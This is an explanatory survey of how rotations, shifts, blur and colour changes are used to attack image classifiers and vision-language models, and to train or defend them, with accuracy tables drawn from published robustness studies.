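# Affine, blur and colour transformations as attacks on image classifiers and as defences against adversarial examples

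## What the transformations do to an image, and the three ways they are used

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Affine transformations (rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing), blurring and colour changes can change that label, even though a person can usually still tell what the picture shows. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), for example, a baseline model mistook a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker. Researchers who study adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model performs when somebody tries to make it err, use these transformations in three ways. They attack classifiers with them, train classifiers on the transformed images, and apply them at random to incoming images to try to disrupt other kinds of attack. The founding experiments date mostly from 2017 to 2022, and new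 versions of the random defence were still appearing in November 2026.

### The classifier, its loss and its errors

A colour image is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 numbers, and we write the full list as x. The network turns x into a probability for every label and returns the label with the highest. A loss function L measures how badly it did. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label y, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters θ to lower the average loss over many labelled images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly.

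An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a model misclassifies it, even though a person would still give it the original label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) splits this definition into two conditions: the classifier's output differs between the original and the changed image, and the two images look alike. The first condition is easy to check, but the second would require a formal account of human perception. Nobody has one, so most researchers use a distance between pixel values instead.

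The most important distance here is ℓ∞ (read "ell-infinity"), the largest change in any single number in the image. A pixel-bounded perturbation changes each number by at most a small amount ε. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) uses ε values of 2/255 and 4/255 to attack models that answer questions about pictures. These values are two and four steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, and the altered image looks much like the original.

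The standard way to find a damaging perturbation of this size is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

For each of the 150,528 numbers, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every number by α in that direction, and Π then brings any number that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks cannot do much better than PGD within a pixel bound.

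### Rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing

An affine map sends the point at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = a·u + b·v + c
v′ = d·u + e·v + f

An affine transformation moves the point (x, y) to (ax + by + c, dx + ey + f), so it is defined by the six numbers a to f. The numbers c and f shift the image. For a rotation by θ degrees, a and e are cos θ, b is −sin θ and d is sin θ. Scaling by a factor s sets a and e to s and leaves b and d at zero. A shear keeps a and e at 1 and makes b non-zero, so each row slides sideways in proportion to its vertical position and a rectangle becomes a parallelogram. All affine transformations keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.

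The trouble starts when the result has to go back onto a grid. Take the pixel ten places to the right of the centre, at (10, 0), and rotate the image by 30 degrees. The pixel lands at (10 cos 30°, 10 sin 30°), or about (8.66, 5), which is between column 8 and column 9, where there is no pixel. Programs therefore work backwards, as Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, set out: for each pixel of the output they compute the point in the source image that it came from, and read off a value there. The output pixel at (10, 0) came from about (8.66, −5). Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest source pixel, the one at (9, −5). Bilinear interpolation averages the surrounding pixels, giving the pixel in column m and row n the weight

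(1 − |x − m|) · (1 − |y − n|)

where (x, y) is the source point and only pixels less than one place away in each direction count. Here that means 0.34 of the pixel at (8, −5) and 0.66 of the pixel at (9, −5). If the first is black and the second white, the output is a grey of 0.66 that may appear nowhere in the original.

So a digital rotation also softens the image slightly, and the softening depends on the steps used to reach the final angle. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS* that rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once. Interpolation may also matter for defences. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025), shifts protected a network better than rotations at the stronger settings, which the paper attributes partly to interpolation artefacts. A shift by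 a whole number of pixels needs no interpolation.

Rotating or shifting an image also leaves part of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues mostly filled the gap with black. To check whether content lost at the edges caused the errors, they also placed images on a larger black canvas before moving them. In a separate test, they filled the gap with a mirror image of the picture near the border. Networks trained with one kind of filling lost significant accuracy on the other, so the choice of filling is part of the transformation. For shifts, Chen and colleagues avoid the gap by wrapping pixels that leave one side around to the other.

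Smaller conventions also differ. According to its documentation, the *affine* function in the PyTorch programming library uses nearest-neighbour interpolation by default and measures angles clockwise, whereas Engstrom and colleagues interpolate bilinearly. The direction of rotation makes no difference when the permitted angles run from −30 to 30 degrees, but it would for a one-sided range.

### Blur

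Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights, known together as the kernel, fall off with distance: along one row, a pixel k places away gets the weight

G(k) = exp(−k² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

and the program then does the same along the columns. Mathematicians call this sliding average a convolution. The width σ sets the strength. At σ = 1 a pixel keeps about 40% of its own value, takes 24% from each immediate neighbour in the row and 5% from each neighbour two places away. That is mild on a large photograph, but it reduces the contrast of black and white stripes one pixel wide to under 2%, leaving an almost even grey.

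Blurs combine more neatly than rotations. Blurring with σ = 3 and then with σ = 4 has the same effect as blurring once with σ = 5, because the values of σ² add. Li and colleagues therefore write their formulas in terms of α = σ², so a blur of strength 4 in their notation has σ = 2 pixels.

### Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue

Brightness and contrast adjustments act directly on the red, green and blue values. Hue and saturation need another description of colour, in which hue is a position on the colour wheel and saturation is vividness, with grey at zero. These definitions are standard, but the formulas for the adjustments differ. The table compares the formulas in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) with those in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*. The user or attacker chooses the factor f.

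| Change | Hsiung and colleagues | PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | add a constant to every value | multiply every value by f |
| Contrast | multiply every value by f | f × value + (1 − f) × the image's mean grey |
| Saturation | multiply the saturation by f | f × value + (1 − f) × the pixel's own grey |
| Hue | add an angle, stopping at the ends of the scale | add a fraction of a turn, wrapping round |

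Hsiung and colleagues use "contrast" for what the library calls brightness, which is multiplying each pixel value by a factor. For a pixel of value 0.6 in an image whose mean grey is 0.5, raising the contrast by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.9 under this formula, but 0.65 under the formula that scales the pixel's distance from the mean. Li and colleagues use a third version, e^k · (x + b), which adds a brightness constant b and then multiplies by a contrast factor e^k. A claim that a model withstands "contrast changes of up to 50%" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

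The library code and the formulas of Hsiung and colleagues also clip brightness and contrast results to the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying every value by 1.5, for example, turns everything above 0.67 into 1 and permanently removes detail in the bright areas.

All of these operations preserve an image's meaning only within limits. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Researchers therefore define a transformation set, which is the range of transformations allowed, such as rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. They choose this range so that a person would still give every transformed image its original label. The choice is a matter of judgement and differs between datasets.

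### Why pixel distance is a poor measure here

A small shift can change every pixel in an image while a person still sees the same pattern. In an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, a shift of four pixels to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, if the pixels that leave on the right come back on the left. Every value changes by 1, the full range, so the shifted image is as far from the original as possible, measured by either the largest change in any value (the ℓ∞ distance) or the sum of squared changes over all pixels. The ℓ∞ distance is about 64 times a bound of 4/255.

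A small shift changes a photograph less overall, but it has the same effect along every sharp edge. Colour changes also quickly exceed the bound. Adding 0.1 to every value brightens the image only modestly, yet it changes each pixel by more than six times 4/255. Engstrom and colleagues note that images close enough in pixel distance do look alike, but that similar-looking images are not always close in pixel distance.

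### Attack, training data, random step

When the transformation is the attack, the attacker looks for the member t of the transformation set T that does most harm:

maximise L(θ, t(x), y) over t in T

That small rotations and shifts are enough to fool good classifiers is the main finding of Engstrom and colleagues.

As training data, transformed images go into the training set with their labels unchanged, so that the network learns to give the same answer to all of them. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) treats training on randomly sheared, scaled and rotated images as a core baseline for robustness to affine changes, and one that is hard to beat. Adversarial training is more demanding. It generates attacked inputs against the current state of the model and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two levels:

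minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L over the permitted changes ]

In the min-max formula, the inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. The formula was used with pixel-bounded perturbations as the permitted changes, but it also allows rotations.

The remaining use is test-time random transformation, which alters each input just before the trained model classifies it. The system computes h(g(x)), where g is the transformation and h the classifier. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested crops among other operations. They cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of each 224-pixel image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the predictions. PGD tunes a perturbation to the exact position of every pixel, so moving or resizing the image disturbs that fit while ideally leaving the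 object recognisable. Chen and colleagues use much the same idea nine years later. Their method smooths the image with filters that average mainly over neighbouring pixels of similar colour, then shifts, rotates or scales it before classification.

### Two attackers who are easy to confuse

Random rotation is meant to defend against a different attacker from the one who rotates images. The attacker who rotates an image controls only a few numbers, such as an angle and two shifts, but the resulting image can lie very far from the original in pixel distance. The attacker whom the defence is meant to stop chooses a pixel-bounded perturbation, which has 150,528 numbers to set but can change each pixel value only slightly. A rotated photograph will normally violate the pixel bound, and no rotation can produce the fine-grained pattern that PGD finds.

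A defence against pixel-bounded perturbations may not protect against transformations, and vice versa. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained to resist pixel-bounded perturbations were no more robust to rotations and shifts, and Hsiung and colleagues describe such networks as fragile under colour changes and rotation. Both groups also tested attacks that apply a transformation and a pixel-bounded perturbation to the same image. A claim that "rotation improves robustness" could refer to either threat, and evidence for one reading gives little support to the other.

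### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none, but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidence scores. Gray-box attacks lie in between.

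PGD on pixels needs white-box access because it uses gradients computed inside the network. One backward pass gives a direction for all 150,528 numbers, while a query gives only the output for one image. An attacker with query access can estimate gradients from many queries, or build adversarial examples on a separate model and hope they transfer. Rotations and shifts require neither approach because the attacker has only three numbers to choose. The attacker can try every combination on a regular grid, or use worst-of-K, which draws K random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. Both methods need only the model's outputs.

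When a random step comes before the classifier, it also matters whether the attacker knows about that step. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called adaptive, and NIST counts it as white-box. Research papers use these terms more loosely. Guo and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the network's architecture and parameters but doesn't know about the transformation. Chen and colleagues use an equivalent setup in their main evaluation, but describe it as "full white-box access to the undefended" model, with the defence added afterwards. They separately test attackers who know about the defence.

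## Rotations and shifts as attacks

An attacker who may only rotate and shift an image has three numbers to choose: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Engstrom and colleagues, whose paper came out as a preprint in 2017 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, wrote the attacker's problem as

maximise L( T(x; δu, δv, θ), y ) over δu, δv and θ

Here T rotates the image x by θ degrees about its centre and then shifts it by δu and δv pixels, while L and y are the loss and the correct label, as before. The experiments used three standard collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 pixels) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories, here 299 pixels). The attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly a tenth of its size,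 or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

For the grid search, Engstrom and colleagues combined 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each image. An image counted as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks with standard training got right.

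| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Grid, rotations and shifts together | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The second row shows average-case accuracy, measured by applying one randomly drawn transformation to each image. The grid rows estimate worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every transformation in the set. On CIFAR-10, a random transformation lowers accuracy by 32 points, which is already bad for a network that might be used with a tilted camera. The network classifies fewer than 3% of the images correctly under every transformation in the grid.

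The two measures differ so much because the attacker needs only one of the 775 settings to fool the network. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few such settings, though a significant fraction failed on a fifth of the grid or more. When they only rotated a sample of ImageNet pictures, the angles that fooled the network were scattered across the range, with correctly classified angles in between, so a tester who checks 10, 20 and 30 degrees can easily miss them.

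Neighbouring shifts in the ImageNet grid are 12 pixels apart, and a setting between two grid points may fool the network even when both neighbours fail to. The 31.4% is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

Rotations caused more errors than shifts on all three datasets. This may be partly because ordinary training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which are much like small shifts. Training without those crops reduced accuracy on the shifts-only grid from 66.2% to 46.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.4% to 45.2% on ImageNet. Combining rotations and shifts also causes errors that neither causes alone. On MNIST, shifts alone cause errors on 10.2% of the digits and rotations alone on 29.0%, which together account for at most 39.2%, while the joint grid causes errors on 74.0%. At least a third of the digits are therefore classified correctly under every rotation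 and every shift on the grid but misclassified when the attacker combines the two.

### Why gradient search fails

The last row of the table is odd because an attacker can use gradients here. Bilinear interpolation makes each output pixel change smoothly with the angle and the two shifts, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to all three. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random setting and took 200 steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of one hundredth of the permitted range.

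Using the gradient to choose the rotation and shift left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 62.7%, slightly higher than a single random transformation did. The two methods were about equal on ImageNet, and the gradient clearly helped only on MNIST. Drawing ten random transformations and keeping the one that hurt the classifier most reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.1%.

To find out why, they plotted the loss of a few images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many local maxima, most of them low. For example, an image's loss might rise from 0 degrees to a small bump at 6 degrees, where the network still gives the right label, and get high enough to cause an error only at a peak at −22 degrees. A search that starts at 3 degrees would climb the bump and stay there. The MNIST surfaces had fewer local maxima but large flat regions, where the near-zero gradient gives the search almost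 no direction.

Pixel-bounded attacks behave differently, as PGD reached nearly the same loss from each of Mądry and colleagues' random starting points. The number of parameters may plausibly explain the difference. When the loss has stopped rising in most directions, a search over 150,528 pixel values can usually still find another direction in which it rises, whereas a search over three parameters has few directions in which to leave a small local maximum. This is an intuition, not a proof, but Engstrom and colleagues also suspect the low dimension. The low dimension also makes grid search practical for the attacker, since 775 trials cover the three parameters tolerably well, while a grid with only two values for each pixel number would need 2 to the power of 150,528 images.

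A tester who relied on gradients, as is normal for pixel attacks, would have concluded that the CIFAR-10 network was 63% accurate under attack, when its real accuracy was below 3%.

### Lost corners and black borders

Rotating a square image by 30 degrees inside a fixed frame pushes about 15% of its area out of view. The network may therefore err because part of the object is missing, which would make the result much less interesting.

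Missing content cannot be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also falls when nothing can leave the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training new networks on images with the larger black canvas. On the joint grid, CIFAR-10 accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%, compared with 2.8% without the canvas. ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, which is lower than the 31.4% without the canvas.

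The loss of pixels pushed past the image edge may explain some of the errors from shifts on small images, because CIFAR-10 accuracy on the shifts-only grid rose from 66.2% to 83.4% when a black canvas surrounded the images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.4% to 28.0%, possibly because a network trained on pictures inside a black frame comes to depend on where the frame is. The ImageNet network trained without random crops scored even lower, at 8.9%, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

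The standard network collapses under the grid attack on CIFAR-10 even without the black filling, which could cause errors simply because it looks unnatural. Grid accuracy was 5.4% when the gaps were filled with a mirror image of the picture and 8.1% when they were filled with black. A difference of a few points means little here, since the main experiment gives 2.8% for the same network with black filling. Mirror filling did raise average-case accuracy, from 60.8% to 66.4%.

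How the gaps left by rotation are filled matters much more once a network has trained on rotated images. A network trained with black gaps scored 59.9% on the grid with black gaps and 40.6% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored gaps scored 54.0% with mirrored gaps and 41.5% with black ones. Alternating between the two during training gave scores above 52% on both.

### Related attacks

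Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard's method, Manitest, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label and uses its size as a score for comparing networks, whereas the grid fixes the range of transformations and counts the failures inside it.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published ManiFool in 2018. It also measures the size of a transformation, as the length of the shortest path along the curved surface that an image's transformed versions form, and it uses gradients to find that path. Because the loss is bumpy, Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool's results always come close to those of an exhaustive search. They add that a path length is harder to interpret than a limit in degrees and pixels.

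Xiao and colleagues (2018) went beyond affine maps by moving each pixel by its own small displacement. Their attack requires the displacements to vary smoothly across the image and optimises them until the network misclassifies the result. A 32×32-pixel image then has 2,048 numbers to adjust, compared with three for a rotation and shift, which may be why gradients work well for this attack. Unlike the grid search, it needs the gradients of the target network or of a substitute.

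### Large image models under small shifts

All of these networks are small by present standards. The evidence indicates that far larger training sets have made some models less vulnerable to shifts.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a fixed one-pixel shift, chosen without any search, fooled modern convolutional networks about 30% of the time. These networks apply the same small filters at every position, which ought to make their predictions independent of an object's position. The procedure shrank each picture and embedded it in a larger frame, a format absent from the networks' training data, so the figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary photographs.

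In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) used a more natural shift. They moved a 224-pixel crop window within a 256-pixel picture, so that a column of real scene enters on one side as another leaves, much as when a camera turns slightly. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they measured how often an attacker who chooses the shift can change the predicted label. One-pixel shifts succeeded on 13.6% of pictures against ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and on 6.6% against DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels. At a shift size of 9 pixels, the rates were 30.2% and 15.8%. OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, did no better than ResNet-50, with rates of 14.6% and 34.8%, but this comparison is loose because the study tested OpenCLIP with a different kind of classifier. Single random shifts of one pixel changed only 2.4% of DINOv2's labels. All these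 rates count changed labels, whether or not the original label was right, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies in the table above.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured the accuracy of XCiT on shifted images. XCiT is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and exchanges information between them. They used a grid of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the opposite edge so that no content was lost. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger of two versions and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller.

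Michaeli and Soudry also tested whether aliasing causes these errors. A network repeatedly reduces the resolution of its internal picture, and aliasing occurs when the fine details that survive depend on how they line up with the coarser grid. They rebuilt XCiT to filter out the details that cause this and to treat all positions alike. The larger rebuilt version scored 81.8% on unaltered images and 81.3% in the worst case, though training took 487 hours instead of 69. These scores are strong evidence that most of the errors under wrap-around shifts come from aliasing and related design choices rather than from difficulty in the pictures.

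Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, partly attribute the errors that CLIP and similar models make on objects in unusual positions to the fact that people take and post photographs upright. However, their rotation tests use steps of 45 degrees, so they provide little evidence about the small angles in Engstrom and colleagues' set.

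### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. Several recent studies have rotated, shifted and scaled their inputs, but these studies measure two different abilities. The first is recognition, which is whether the model still answers correctly about the content of a rotated image. The second is reasoning about rotation, such as judging whether one picture is a rotated copy of another. Only a failure of recognition corresponds to the attack in this section.

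The closest match to small rotations and shifts comes from Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. They moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of 4, with wrap-around, and rotated them by 30 degrees in each direction on an enlarged canvas, so nothing fell outside the frame. They then counted the images for which at least one version changed the model's answer:

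| Model | Any shift (%) | Either rotation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 14 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 16 |

The last two rows are based on only 560 images, and newer models have since replaced both systems. Scaling by a factor of 0.9 had a milder effect on some models, changing 2% of answers for LLaVA and InternVL but 8% for GPT-4o. The rotation column is harder to interpret because the answers to a few questions, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", depend on orientation. When Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out those questions and rotated the images through the full range of angles, answers to the other questions changed less often, but a considerable number still changed.

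Shifts and rotations can correct a model's mistakes as well as cause new ones. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on Qwen3-VL-2B, using four samples of 3,500 images each. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was 61.7%. At least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of images, and at least one rotation did so for 16.6%. Shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, while for rotations the counts were 390 and 262. Average accuracy therefore hardly changes, and the model would look stable to a tester who checked only the average. An attacker, however, can choose the shifts that cause errors and ignore those that correct them. Wani and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive as smaller ones.

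*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested reasoning, by asking six models whether rotating one image could produce another. The correct answer was "yes" for half the pairs, so guessing would score 50%. On photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% because it answered "no" to nearly everything. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, the two strongest models scored only 75.6% and 76.9%.

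In the same study's recognition task, the models had to name the main object from a list of seven. All six scored 100% on photographs and at least 94.5% on sketches. These scores don't establish robustness to rotation, because the models saw the upright image next to the rotated one and could have named the object from the upright image alone. For scaling, Qiu and colleagues shrank a character to between 10% and 90% of its size and asked whether it matched the full-size original. This matching task is closer to recognition than the rotation question is. Every model scored above 98% on printed Latin letters but between 74% and 83% on the 50 scripts, many of them rare, so performance evidently depends heavily on familiarity with the symbol.

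*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates recognising rotated text from reasoning about rotation. It uses short strings that become other readable strings when turned upside down, as 86 becomes 98. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the turned strings correctly when shown them, but correctly predicted only 0.3% from the original images. The best of nine open models predicted 6.1%. The prediction task tests reasoning and the reading task tests recognition, but neither score measures how well a model resists a label-preserving attack, because the turned strings look normal and the rotation changes the correct answer. *RotBench* (2025), which asks models to identify how an image has been rotated, also tests reasoning.

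## Colour changes and blur as attacks

Recolouring an image leaves its objects in place, without the black corners or tilt that can reveal a rotation. Blur softens edges but also preserves the layout of the scene. The simplest of these attacks adjusts two numbers for the whole image and the most flexible adjusts nearly 50,000, but two are enough to fool an ordinary network on most small images.

### One shift for the whole image

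The two-number attack comes from Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. It describes each pixel by its hue (here running from 0 to 1), its saturation and its value, which is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attack then adds one shift to every hue and another to every saturation, and leaves the value alone:

hue′ = (hue + δ_H) mod 1
saturation′ = saturation + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

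The attack runs up to 1,000 trials, each with a random hue shift and a random saturation shift, and stops at the first pair that fools the network. The hue shift can come from anywhere on the colour wheel, but on trial i the saturation shift must lie between −i/1,000 and i/1,000. Early trials therefore change almost nothing but hue, and the attack tries strong saturation changes, which make a picture look grey or garish, only after milder ones have failed. Hosseini and Poovendran justify the unlimited hue shifts by the "shape bias" that psychologists have found in people, who name a new object by its shape more than by its other features.

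On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the images fooled it on the first trial. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel-bounded perturbations did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

Keeping the value fixed preserves an object's structure only roughly. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, although yellow looks far brighter. A yellow bird is faint against a white wall, but shifting its hue by 180 degrees turns it dark blue and makes it stand out sharply. A hue shift can therefore strengthen or weaken edges as well as recolour the areas between them, and some of the errors may come from these changes to the edges.

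### A smooth recolouring function

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) replaced the single shift with a function that maps each colour to a new colour. Two pixels of the same colour always change in the same way, wherever they are in the image. The attack, ReColorAdv, could for example darken all the reds and leave the greens nearly unchanged.

The attack represents f as a three-dimensional grid over the space of colours, with a new colour stored at each grid point. A colour between grid points is mapped to a weighted average of the colours stored at the eight points around it. With 25 steps for each of red, green and blue, the grid has 15,625 points and 46,875 numbers to set, about 15 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Most of these numbers have no effect on any one image, since its 1,024 pixels can contain at most 1,024 colours.

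Two limits keep the result natural. No colour may move by more than 0.1 along any axis, which is about 25 steps on the 256-level scale and three times the usual allowance for pixel-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10. A penalty also discourages neighbouring grid points from moving in different directions, so that if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too. Laidlaw and Feizi obtained better-looking results in CIELUV, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. They set the limit in CIELUV at 0.06 on each rescaled axis and used a coarser grid for lightness, because a fine one sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

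The search uses 300 steps of projected gradient descent. It reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 5.9% with the RGB grid and to 3.0% with CIELUV. Converting every image to greyscale first gave little protection, since the attack can also change lightness, and the accuracy of a network trained that way still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

Combining recolouring with pixel-bounded perturbations allows changes that neither allows alone, which Laidlaw and Feizi prove for a simple case. For example, if two pixels both have the value 0.8, an attacker who may darken the whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03 can lower both to 0.72 and then raise the first to 0.75. Darkening alone would leave the pixels equal, and a change of at most 0.03 could not lower the second by 0.08. A network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training against pixel-bounded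 perturbations, kept 59.2% accuracy under the recolouring attack ReColorAdv and 53.6% under a pixel-bounded attack. Its accuracy was 22.0% under both together, and 5.7% when the attack also moved pixels slightly out of position.

That 59.2% is surprisingly high compared with the 8.4% that Hosseini and Poovendran measured on a network with similar training. The most likely reason is that ReColorAdv shifts each colour only a little, whereas an unrestricted hue shift can turn a red car green. The smaller shifts may be close enough to the changes used in training for some of the network's robustness to carry over.

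### Recolouring by region, and what people notice

Other attacks choose colours separately for different parts of a scene. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), ColorFool divides the image into regions such as sky or skin, finds those where people are sensitive to colour, and shifts colours accordingly. It searches for these shifts by random trials. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) draws plausible colours for each region from a library and refines them with the gradients of a substitute network, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target network.

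Papers proposing these attacks generally describe the results as natural-looking. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 people, 196 of whom judged colour attacks. Each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passed if the average ratings for real and attacked photographs differed by no more than 0.2. All three colour attacks failed: the global hue and saturation shift, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv, which recolours regions with a colourisation network. The attacks targeted a network trained to resist pixel-bounded perturbations, so some may have needed stronger colours than they would have against an ordinary network. The study didn't include ReColorAdv, whose limits are much tighter.

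### Blur that imitates motion

A camera blurs a moving object because its sensor adds up light while the object crosses the frame. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) turns this into an attack in which the attacker chooses the direction and extent of the motion. A separate network first finds the main object. The attack picks one shift for the object and another for the background, divides each into 15 small steps, and averages the 15 resulting images with adjustable weights. This gives 34 numbers, two for each shift and 15 weights for each region.

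All three limits are loose or moderate. The shifts may cover up to 40% of the image, the blur may combine at most 15 copies, and the unshifted image must keep the largest weight. The shifts use the same smooth interpolation as the rotations in the previous section, so the attack can follow gradients. It takes ten steps.

On a set of ImageNet-like photographs, a motion-blur attack fooled the Inception-v3 network 65.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% for Gaussian blur. Blurring only the object succeeded 21.0% of the time, and blurring only the background 30.9%. A version that gave every pixel its own weights reached 89.2%, but its output looks like noise rather than motion. A strong pixel-bounded attack, which limits how much each pixel can change, reached 97.8%. When the images made to fool Inception-v3 were tested on four defended systems, the motion blur fooled them 31% to 49% of the time,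 and the pixel-bounded attack only 7% to 21%. Later pixel-bounded attacks designed for such transfer roughly matched the blur.

With 15 to 35 copies, the deblurring program DeblurGANv2 usually corrected more than half of the errors caused by ordinary motion blur, but a smaller share of those caused by the attack.

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues also tried to produce the blur by moving a camera. Because a real sensor gathers light evenly, they set all the weights equal and gave the object and background the same motion. In a driving simulator with 70 parked cars, they computed a camera path for each car, moved the virtual camera along it and averaged the pictures taken on the way. The blurred pictures fooled Inception-v3 on 85.3% of the cars, but three other networks on only 10% to 15%. The attack also worked in a demonstration with a hand-held phone, but this used only one cup.

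An attacker may be able to blur an image without handling the camera. Poltergeist, an earlier attack on camera stabilisers, showed that sound can disturb the stabiliser and blur the picture. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds on it to test driving systems against vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur, along with three blurs that imitate dust on the lens and a distortion set by the focal length. Attackers can also use lighting to change colour and brightness, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) applies this method to models that answer questions about images.

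### Several changes at once

Hsiung and colleagues (preprint 2022, conference paper 2023) combined changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with a pixel-bounded perturbation. The attack may shift the hue by up to half a turn and the brightness by up to 0.2 in either direction, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, and rotate the image by up to 10 degrees. The pixel bound is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

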